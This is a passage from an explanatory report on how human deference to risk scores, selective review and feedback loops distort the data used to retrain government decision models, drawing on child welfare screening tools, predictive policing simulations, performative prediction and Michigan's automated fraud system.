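More generally, let a be the agreement rate when officials don't see the score, and d the share of cases in which they defer to it. The recorded agreement rate is then d + (1 − d)a. A recorded rate of 90 percent could mean that officials never defer and agree with the model 90 percent of the time, or that they defer in 80 percent of cases and agree in half of the rest. To tell these apart, the city needs some decisions by officials who haven't seen the score, so that it can estimate a.

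### Automation bias and selective adherence

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistakes that automation bias can cause. An official makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error if she follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people over-relied on automated systems more when tasks were complex or time was short, and less when they had to answer to others for their decisions. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a useful system after seeing it make mistakes. Aversion keeps the labels independent of the score, but it also means that officials ignore the model's correct recommendations.

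It is less clear that people defer more to an algorithm than to a human adviser. In one survey experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were not significantly more likely to follow the algorithm, and a second experiment had the same result. But participants may have deferred to both kinds of adviser, and a label copied from an expert's advice is no more independent than one copied from a score. Officials who have used a tool for years may also trust it more than participants who saw it once.

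The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. Following advice when it fits a prior belief is called selective adherence. An experiment about teachers can't show how common this is among caseworkers, but real bail decisions show a similar pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

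Selective adherence can put bias into the labels even if the model treats two groups alike. Suppose the model wrongly recommends refusing 100 claims from group A and 100 from group B. Caseworkers find the recommendations for group A surprising, so they recheck the files and overturn 60 of those recommendations. They overturn only 20 for group B. The records now contain 40 wrong refusals for group A and 80 for group B.

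### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is an unusually well-documented case of officials working with a score. Call screeners hear allegations of abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, they have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of data elements to predict whether a child will later enter foster care, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). The data come from a county warehouse that covers child welfare, mental health, jail and public benefits, among other services. The warehouse held more than 640 million records on about 1 million people when Associated Press (2017) reported on the tool.

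The first version of Allegheny County's screening tool, which the county replaced in December 2018, contained two models. One predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home, and the other predicted whether the hotline would receive another call about the same child. Each model gave every child in the call a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example with two children. The older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for another call, and the younger child scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees 15. She can't tell from that number alone whether it is for placement or another call. The county later acknowledged that another call was less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect than placement was.

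If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. A screener could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The county doesn't show the score to anyone who handles the case afterwards. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department says the score therefore can't affect investigators' assessments or decisions to remove a child from home. This also protects the placement label, but only partly, because the score influences which families investigators visit.

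### What screeners did with wrong scores

During the tool's early use, a technical fault made database queries return zero for some counts and yes-or-no indicators that should have had other values, so the models received wrong inputs. Most of the scores on screen were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been. They analysed 11,802 referrals on which screeners had a real choice, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate and those about an investigation already under way.

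The tool clearly changed screeners' decisions. They chose about 45 percent of calls for investigation both before and after its introduction, probably because the county lacked the capacity for more, but they chose different calls. Among those that deserved a mandatory mark according to the corrected scores, the share rose from 58 to 71 percent. Even so, screeners did not follow the tool blindly, and they partly corrected its mistakes:

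| Calls | Share that screeners chose for investigation |
| --- | --- |
| All calls that the tool marked as mandatory | 66 percent |
| Calls that the tool wrongly marked as mandatory | 57 percent |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, but too low | Almost 60 percent |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, and correct or too high | About 30 percent |

Screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low. They chose calls that deserved a mandatory mark for investigation at about the same rate whatever score was on the screen, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that screeners discounted inflated scores, except among the highest ones. More than half of the wrongly marked calls led to an investigation, but this figure is hard to interpret because an investigation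 may have been reasonable even for a family that didn't qualify for the mark, such as one with a corrected placement score of 17.

Investigators' findings support the screeners' corrections. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15 percent of the others. Investigators didn't see the score, so they can't have been copying it.

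These results are good evidence that officials can notice when a model has the wrong data, but weaker evidence that they can notice when it misjudges a family from the right data. This is because De-Arteaga and colleagues measured errors by comparing the model's scores with its own corrected scores. Screeners could look up a family's true history in the county's records when the model had received zeros instead. They had also learned to decide without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. The tool didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault or persuaded screeners to trust the wrong inputs.

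### What caseworkers say when they see a score

Decision records rarely show why an official followed or ignored a score. To find out, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). Teams there decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and a tool similar to Allegheny's predicts placement within two years on the same 20-point scale. The transcripts cover 207 reports from 41 meetings. The county randomly assigned some of the reports to teams that could see the score. These teams discussed the family's history and the new report, and opened the score only after reaching an initial view.

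The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described mid-range scores as "useless". For each score, the screen also showed the percentage of children with that score whom the tool expected to enter care, which was less than 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. A team could have agreed to normally investigate cases above a certain percentage, but Eiermann and colleagues never saw caseworkers discuss the percentages, perhaps because the score was more prominent or because the percentages differed little in the middle of the range.

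Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view, but when a score didn't match, the caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's past or to risk factors such as alcohol, or that it had no information about the current situation. In one case, they screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

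Some of these objections were sound, because the tool didn't use the new report. Others came from misunderstanding the tool. For example, caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool didn't use them. Some caseworkers admitted they hadn't read the training materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reversed its decision. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already handling an open report about the same child.

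A statistical test also found no significant link between scores and decisions, but the estimate was not very precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of a ten-point higher score ranged from a decrease of more than 60 percent in the odds of an investigation to an increase of almost 80 percent. The lack of a link is also puzzling, because if caseworkers and the tool were both good at identifying the same risk, decisions and scores should be related even if the caseworkers never looked at the scores. One explanation is that caseworkers had to decide whether the current report called for a visit now, while the tool used older records to predict placement over two years.

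The labels in Douglas County therefore seem to have reflected mostly the caseworkers' own judgment, at least when the tool was new. This finding may not generalize, because the study covers one county, the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and the county has since updated the tool. In Allegheny County, where a high score came with a mandatory mark and a supervisor's check, decisions changed considerably.

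### Does human oversight work?

Many governments rely on officials to catch a model's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions a system makes on its own, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption.

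His examples include officials who trusted algorithms too much and others who trusted them too little. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, usually to detain people whom the tool recommended for release, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Of the usual remedies, explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green considers it unreasonable to ask officials to check a model that their agency adopted because it predicts better than they do.

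Green also objects that oversight rules let agencies make a poor model seem safe enough to use by promising that an official has the final say. If something goes wrong, managers and vendors can blame the official, who had no part in choosing or designing the system. He would instead require agencies to show in advance that a model is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

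A high agreement rate can mean that officials are only rubber-stamping the model's decisions, as some of the guidance Green reviewed assumes, but it can also mean that the model is good, so a quota of overrides would not make oversight meaningful. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk score in sentencing, then upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. But as Green points out, a score that never changes a decision is useless. If it does change decisions, they are no longer independent of the model, so an agency can't also use them as an independent check on it.

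Green mentions the Allegheny study as evidence on the other side, but the two positions are compatible, because officials can catch most of a model's errors and still make decisions worse overall. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and that officials correct 60 of them but also override 90 of the 900 correct ones. They have caught most of the errors, but the number of wrong decisions has risen from 100 to 130. Whether these officials seem to help therefore depends on whether a researcher counts caught errors or correct decisions.

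The officials' circumstances probably matter too. Allegheny's screeners had other information, including the phone call and the family's correct records, so they could assess the case without judging the quality of a prediction. A police officer comparing two faces may have little else to go on. If this explains the difference, officials should catch wrong inputs more often than wrong predictions from correct inputs, and screeners who learned the job before the tool arrived should do better than those who joined later. An agency could test both claims, but it would need records of more than the final decision.

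### What to record for later training

An agency that wants to train on these decisions later should save at least four things for each case: the official's view before seeing the score, the score shown, the final decision and the reason for any override. In the following invented records from Marta's city, a score above 0.5 is a recommendation to approve.

| Claim | View before the score | Score shown | Final decision | Recorded reason |
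| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | Approve | 0.81 | Approve | None |
| G | Refuse | 0.81 | Approve | "High score" |
| H | Approve | 0.22 | Approve | "Landlord confirmed eviction date by phone" |
| J | Refuse | 0.78 | Refuse | "Payslip belongs to someone else" |

Without the additional columns, F, G and H would be recorded only as approvals. With them, the developer can see that the caseworker and the model reached the same answer independently on F, and that the caseworker probably deferred to the model on G. On H and J, she relied on information that the model may not have had. The developer could train on the caseworker's earlier views instead of her final decisions, which would avoid training the model on what was probably its own answer in G. But the final decision can be the better label, because a score can remind a caseworker of something she overlooked. It is therefore as important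 to record the reason for a change of mind as the reason for an override.

The early view is only useful if the official records it before the score appears and can't edit it afterwards. Douglas County's teams already had an initial discussion before opening the score, so recording its result would have taken little extra work. Asking for a first decision may also improve the final one, and Green lists it among the more promising ways to help people work with algorithms. But an official who knows a score is coming may put less effort into her first view. She may also try to guess the score, as some Douglas County caseworkers did for fun. After a few years with the tool, even her first view may reflect what she has learned from it.

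The agency should save the score as the official saw it, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. De-Arteaga and colleagues could calculate the correct scores for calls made before the tool was introduced, but they couldn't reproduce what the faulty system would have displayed. The agency should also save the inputs, since case records change. For example, the county may list a different person as the suspected perpetrator a few months later.

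Allegheny County required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for some overrides. A written justification gives a developer more information than the decision alone. But if disagreeing with the model takes ten minutes of paperwork and agreeing takes one click, busy officials have a reason to agree. The city could even out the effort by asking for a short reason in every case, or in some of the cases where the caseworker agrees with the model. A few fixed categories, such as "new information", "wrong data" and "score misses context", would make the answers easier to analyse, and a free-text field could record details like the landlord's phone call.

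## How does a model in use change the data it is retrained on?

Agencies retrain their models on new cases to keep up with drift, meaning changes in the cases, the law or official practice that make old data a poor guide. But a model in use causes some of these changes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues therefore advise caution about retraining when a model's output strongly influences its future training data, a cycle called a feedback loop.

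Apart from officials' deference to scores, a model can affect the data it is later retrained on in three ways. Its scores can determine which cases officials check, and therefore which errors they find. Acting on a prediction can change the predicted outcome. And a language model's draft can enter the file as if an official had written it.

### Finding errors where officials look

Suppose Marta's city pays benefits to two large groups, A and B, and 10 percent of the files in each group contain an error. Investigators have checked 600 files from group A and 400 from group B, so the records hold 60 errors from A and 40 from B. The city now has 1,000 new checks to assign, and the table shows the results it can expect.

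| How the city assigns the new checks | Checks in A and B | Errors found in A and B | All errors on record | Errors per check, old and new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to recorded errors | 600 and 400 | 60 and 40 | 120 and 80 | 10 percent in both |
| All to the "riskier" group | 1,000 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 160 and 40 | 10 percent in both |

If the city assigns checks in proportion to recorded errors, the 60:40 split persists, and each year's results seem to confirm it. If the city instead sends every investigator to group A, that group has four times as many recorded errors as group B after a single round. A model trained on these counts would rate group A as much riskier, even though the groups are identical.

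Dividing errors by checks removes the illusion, since 160 errors in 1,600 checks and 40 errors in 400 checks are both 10 percent. To do this, the city has to record the checks that found nothing. It also has to pick files the same way in both groups, as with the districts of North and South, and keep checking both. If group B's error rate rises to 20 percent after the city stops checking it, the records will still show 40 errors in 400 checks.

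### The urn model

The 60:40 split persists only on average, and chance can move it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of this process. Predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. In the model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she observes a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

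When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level unrelated to crime. This level follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the final share of red averages 60 percent and lies between about 50 and 69 percent in 95 percent of runs. With 6 red and 4 black balls, the range is about 30 to 86 percent. A police department with few old records could therefore end up strongly favouring either area by chance.

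The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If the officer observes a crime on 10 percent of her visits to area A and 11 percent of her visits to area B, area B's share of the balls approaches 100 percent. When the urn is evenly split, 52.4 percent of new balls are area B's (0.11 / 0.21). This makes her more likely to visit area B the next day, which raises its share of new balls further.

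However, the result describes the very long run. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour must grow to about 7,200 balls before area B's share reaches 60 percent, and to more than a trillion before it reaches 90 percent. The share grows faster when crime rates differ more, or when old records expire and recent discoveries dominate.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime, and gave every ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing in each round. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but the urn eventually sent all of them there.

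Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. If reported and observed crimes count equally, the researchers' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60 percent of patrols, only slightly more than it should get. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes received too few predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate.

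Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers observe. After observing a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if this ball has the other colour. If s is the share of red balls and λ is the chance of observing a crime on a visit, the probabilities of adding a ball are:

red: s × λ(A) × (1 − s)

black: (1 − s) × λ(B) × s

If 90 percent of patrols go to area A, the police discard 90 percent of the crimes they observe there and 10 percent of those they observe in area B. If s is the share of patrols sent to area A, the rates at which the two areas add balls to the urn both contain the factor s(1 − s), so new balls enter in the ratio of the true crime rates. Crimes that residents report do not need this filter.

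Discarding records wastes information. The police could instead keep every observed crime and weight it by one divided by the probability of a patrol in that area, as with the seldom-investigated reports in Allegheny County. This is the same idea as dividing errors by checks. Neither method helps if an area gets no patrols, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if recorded crime doesn't follow true crime.

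They also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial program that uses the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where crime will happen. In 300 simulated years, its uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs. With the correction, they still fluctuated, but around the right ratio.

### The Oakland simulation and real police departments

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (2016), an influential earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They applied PredPol's published algorithm to the city's police records of drug crime. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, but a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm picked places for extra patrols on each day of 2011, and these patrols would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the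 rate of white people, although both groups used drugs at about the same rate.

In this part of the simulation, the patrols added nothing to the records, so there was no loop. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would observe 20 percent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data used for later predictions. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

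The simulation doesn't show that real patrols have this effect. The 20 percent was an assumption, no officer followed the predictions, and the simulated patrols never deterred a crime. Critics objected that PredPol didn't predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison. She adds that the loop would make the data unrepresentative even if the original records were a fair sample of crime. This holds in the simulation only because of the assumed 20 percent.

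Evidence from real patrols is less clear. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map of 20 small target areas. Each day, a random draw decided whether the algorithm or a police analyst made the map. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days.

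This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but we can learn little from it about feedback. The algorithm was trained on reports of burglary and car crime, so an arrest couldn't directly raise its next prediction. The trial lasted less than eight months in each division, and the analysts may have been biased too. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on arrests could behave worse. The Markup (2021), a newsroom that investigates technology, also notes that PredPol's founders did this research.

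The Markup analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions made for 38 US police and sheriff's departments between 2018 and 2021. The predictions were concentrated in neighbourhoods with many Black, Latino and poor residents. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the target areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. Predictions can feed back through arrest data only if they lead to more arrests, so this is evidence against such a loop in these departments. Officers may have ignored the predictions, but most departments refused to release records that would show whether they did.

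Chicago offers clearer evidence that a prediction can change police records. In 2013, its police department listed 426 people whom a model rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence, and left local commanders to decide what to do about them. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were just as likely to become victims of a shooting, but more likely to be arrested for one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

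The Chicago model used records of who had been arrested together, so new arrests could have raised the scores of listed people and their acquaintances. But the list never changed during the evaluation, according to slides published by the National Academies, so new arrests didn't feed back into it through retraining. Rotterdam's welfare model did learn from its own earlier selections, but we don't know how much they shifted its later scores because the city withheld the labels. These government cases each show part of a feedback loop, while the evidence that bias grows with each round of retraining comes from simulations.

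A feedback loop doesn't require machine learning either. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found similar feedback in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. A city that abandons its predictive model may therefore keep the loop. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, so the Oakland result doesn't show which neighbourhoods another city would over-police.

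### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Patrols can also reduce the number of records by preventing crimes. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an average of 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts' maps. Only the 7.4 percent drop was statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. In the paper's example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects her to default, and the high rate makes a default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a warning of harm leads to help that prevents the harm.

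To describe what happens when an agency retrains such a model, the researchers write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z. Each round of retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that the previous model produced:

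θ(t+1) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model:

θ(PS) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ(PS))

In an invented example, 40 percent of families with certain features would be evicted if the city did nothing. The city gives more help to families with higher scores, and every 10 points of score lowers the eviction rate by 5 points. The eviction rate is therefore 40 percent minus half the score. Each new model learns the rate that resulted from using the last one:

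| Model | Score | Eviction rate while the city uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, trained on data from before the program | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| Second | 20 percent | 30 percent |
| Third | 30 percent | 25 percent |
| Fourth | 25 percent | 27.5 percent |
| Stable model | 26.7 percent | 26.7 percent |

The stable model's score exactly matches the eviction rate, so retraining doesn't change it. But more families lose their homes than under the first model, whose score was twice the eviction rate. A developer who looks only at accuracy would prefer the stable model, even though the families would be better off with the first one, which costs the city more.

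Retraining doesn't always converge. If every 10 points of score lowered the eviction rate by 10 points, the score would alternate between 40 percent and zero forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data and the error function has a suitable shape. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function and β limits how quickly its slope can change. With squared error, γ and β are equal in the eviction example, so the condition is ε < 1. In the table ε is 0.5, and in the alternating version it is 1.

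Even when retraining converges on a stable model, that model may be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where outcomes react strongly to the model, and the only stable model has the largest average error of all the available models when each is tested on the data its own use produces. An agency therefore can't substitute retraining for deciding which outcomes it wants.

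The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This is rarely true of a government model, because laws and the economy change. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe this as a known problem in fraud detection, where some people adapt to avoid discovery and the agency has to keep updating its model.

### A correct warning that looks false

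When help works, the records can make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose a city's model correctly gives 100 families a 60 percent risk of eviction without help. The city helps all of them, and only 15 lose their homes, so the other 85 warnings look like false alarms. If a developer retrains the model on these outcomes without accounting for the help, the model will give similar families a risk of 15 percent the next year. The city then stops helping them, and 60 in every 100 lose their homes.

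A bad model combined with a useless program could produce the same records. If only 15 of the families had ever been at risk and the help made no difference, the city would also see 100 warnings and 15 evictions. The label "not evicted" doesn't distinguish a family that the city saved from one that was never in danger.

To tell the two explanations apart, the developer needs to know which families received help and what happened to similar families who didn't. She could then predict the risk of eviction without help, a form of counterfactual prediction, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend. Data from before the program may be useful if rents and laws haven't changed much since. But if the city now helps every family above a certain score, it gets no new data on what would happen to those families without help, just as a court can't see how detained defendants would have behaved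 if released.

In child welfare, a high risk score can change the outcome it predicts in either direction. It can lead to a visit and then to support that keeps a child at home, which makes the warning look false. But if the visit reveals problems that lead to foster care, the warning looks correct, even if the agency would never have removed the child without the visit. The placement label alone doesn't show which effect is stronger. Hiding the score from investigators, as Allegheny County does, doesn't remove either effect.

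### Drafts in the case file

A language model that drafts case notes can change the text that later models are trained on. Suppose software drafts the note explaining each decision in Marta's city, and a caseworker edits and signs it. When caseworkers write notes alone, 10 percent mention a phone call that influenced the decision. The software's only input is the form, so its drafts never mention calls, and busy caseworkers add them to 2 percent of drafts. If 70 percent of notes start as software drafts, 4.4 percent of all notes mention a call. A model trained on these notes would underestimate how often calls influence decisions, and a signed note would not show whether software wrote most of it.

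The loss can grow if each new model learns from text the previous one wrote. If every model omits a fifth of the unusual details in its training notes and officials restore none of them, a detail that starts in 10 percent of notes appears in about 1 percent after ten rounds. Common phrases survive because every draft repeats them, while the first details to disappear are the exceptions, which are often the reason to have an official look at the case.

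This feedback loop can occur without retraining. If a caseworker signs a draft that contains a poor reason, software that reuses the wording of earlier decisions can copy that reason into the next case, where it looks like the office's settled practice. The Danish proposal to return finalised drafts to the training data would deliberately complete this loop.

The argument for this loop is based on reasoning about how it would work, not on measurements from an agency that retrained a model on its own drafts. Research on models that read case notes provides only indirect evidence. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), researchers and staff at a large Canadian child welfare agency tested whether language tools could track families' progress towards the goals in their service plans. The tools included Llama 3.1, a language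 model that can run on an agency's own computers.

The tools could help identify progress or departures from a plan, but they missed developments that took a trained social worker's judgement to recognise, which were the ones caseworkers would have wanted help with. Software that drafts notes might leave out the same kind of information, although writing is a different task and newer models may do better. If one model writes the notes and another uses them to assess risk, the second loses any evidence the first leaves out.

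An agency can limit the problem by saving each of the model's drafts with the signed version and marking which sentences an official wrote or changed. A developer can then leave unedited drafts out of the training data or give them less weight. The agency also needs some notes that officials write without a draft, because a caseworker who edits a fluent text may not notice what is missing from it.

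## What is lost when the decision is fully automated?

A caseworker who edits a machine's draft can still mention a phone call that the draft left out. If she signs every draft unchanged, or the system decides without her, the file contains no new human judgement. The agency can then either retrain the model on recent decisions, which are now the model's own output, or keep the originally trained model. Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt, who describe this dilemma in their study of Danish administrative law, think neither option keeps a system up to date.

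### Retrain or freeze

Their example is the Danish rule on compensation for parents of seriously ill children. The rule's wording can stay the same for decades while doctors identify new illnesses and diagnose old ones differently. A caseworker can decide that such an illness counts as serious, and colleagues who look up her decision may follow it. If the system decides every claim, the files will contain no such decisions by caseworkers.

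In a hypothetical example, the original training data contain 100 claims for children with long-lasting exhaustion, of which caseworkers approved 20. Doctors later trace the exhaustion to a serious illness, and well-informed caseworkers would approve 80 of every 100 such claims. The system receives 100 of these claims a year and approves any that score above 0.5.

| Year | Score from the frozen model | Score from the model retrained every year | Share that informed caseworkers would approve |
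| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80 percent |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80 percent |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.07 | 80 percent |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80 percent |

Both models refuse every claim. The retrained one also becomes more certain each year, because it is trained on its own 100 refusals as if they were new evidence. Its decision on a claim depends only on the recorded features and the previous model, so using that decision as a label adds no new information about the child.

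Olsen and colleagues argue that officials can develop a practice because they respond to things outside the statute and the case files, such as budgets, signals from policymakers and changes in society. The resulting changes in practice aren't always improvements. US asylum judges became much stricter within a few years, and a model frozen when they granted more than half of all claims would probably still be approving similar applicants at about that rate. Some people would prefer the frozen model, but they should have to defend keeping the old practice. An agency that simply stops updating its software keeps the old practice without defending it. As a remedy, Olsen and colleagues propose that officials keep drafting some decisions themselves.

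### Drift that only new decisions reveal

The developer can detect some kinds of drift without any new decisions. If more large families apply for Marta's hardship payment, the developer can see this by comparing this year's forms with last year's. This is a change in P(X), the distribution of the features. But if the right answer changes for claims with the same features, P(Y | X) changes while the forms look the same as before, and the developer needs new labels to detect it.

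Suppose the city's system approves 6,000 routine claims a year by itself, and caseworkers would refuse 1 percent of them. A new rent law then protects tenants with a certain kind of lease from eviction, so a further 5 percent of the routine claims no longer qualify. The application form doesn't ask about the lease, so the model's inputs and scores stay the same. It still approves 6,000 claims, but caseworkers would now refuse about 360 of them, up from 60, and the people wrongly paid have no reason to complain.

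Suppose caseworkers decide a random 10 percent of these claims without seeing the model's answer, much as Canadian visa officers did in their daily blind check. In a normal year they would disagree with the model on about 6 of the 600 claims. After the rent law they would disagree on about 36. Chance alone would produce more than 12 disagreements in fewer than one year in 100, so the city could be confident that something had changed. With 50 checks a month, it could tell within two months, when it should see about 6 disagreements instead of the expected 1. Chance would produce that many less than one time in 1,000.

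The count doesn't show whether the applicants are different, the law has changed, or a new manager has told caseworkers to be stricter. If the caseworkers give reasons and 30 of the 36 refusals mention a protected lease, the developer knows which question to add to the form. The check also depends on what the caseworkers know. If nobody has told them about the rent law, they will approve the same claims as the model, and the count will stay at about 6.

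### When officials see only the hard cases

An agency that automates only its easy cases has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the city receives 10,000 claims a year and the system approves the 6,000 routine ones. The other 4,000 go to caseworkers, who approve half. When caseworkers decided everything, they approved about 79 percent of all claims. Their decisions now have an approval rate of 50 percent and include no routine claims.

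A developer who retrains the model on the caseworkers' new decisions has no recent examples of routine claims. She can add the system's 6,000 approvals as labels, which means training the model on its own answers, or use caseworkers' decisions from before the launch, which freezes how the model handles routine claims. If the city trains only on the last three years of data, those older decisions will drop out too, and three years after the launch no routine claim in the training data will have a caseworker's label.

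The caseworkers' experience becomes narrower too. Someone hired after the launch spends her days on claims that colleagues refuse half the time, and may never handle an ordinary one. If this makes caseworkers suspicious enough to wrongly refuse a further 3 percent of routine claims, the 600 checks for drift will produce about 24 disagreements instead of 6, although neither the law nor the applicants have changed. The city might then adjust a sound model to match its caseworkers' mistaken refusals.

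Direct evidence of such skill loss among government caseworkers is scarce. The nearest is in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece in which the social psychologist Spatola (2026) briefly describes his own research. He reports that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola doesn't give the size of the effect, and his subjects still had a part in each decision. His research is therefore better evidence that people become less vigilant than that officials forget how to do their jobs. Full automation could be more harmful, since officials get no practice, or less harmful, since it doesn't train them to agree with a machine.

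An agency also needs skilled officials if it ever has to take decisions back from its system. Michigan's unemployment agency did so in August 2015, when it stopped letting a computer decide fraud cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that trained staff have since investigated and decided every case, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information.

### Michigan's MiDAS

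The software that decided Michigan's fraud cases, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), applied fixed rules that the agency called logic trees. It did not learn from past decisions. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from a lawsuit by people accused of fraud, calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The case therefore can't show the effects of retraining or freezing a model, but it offers unusually detailed evidence on removing human checks.

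Michigan had strong financial reasons to automate. After the 2008 recession, its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state's auditor found that it might have missed millions in overpayments, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. MiDAS, introduced around 2013, compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had said, and sent a questionnaire to claimants when the two didn't match. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they used the online system and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS classified them as having deliberately misled the agency.

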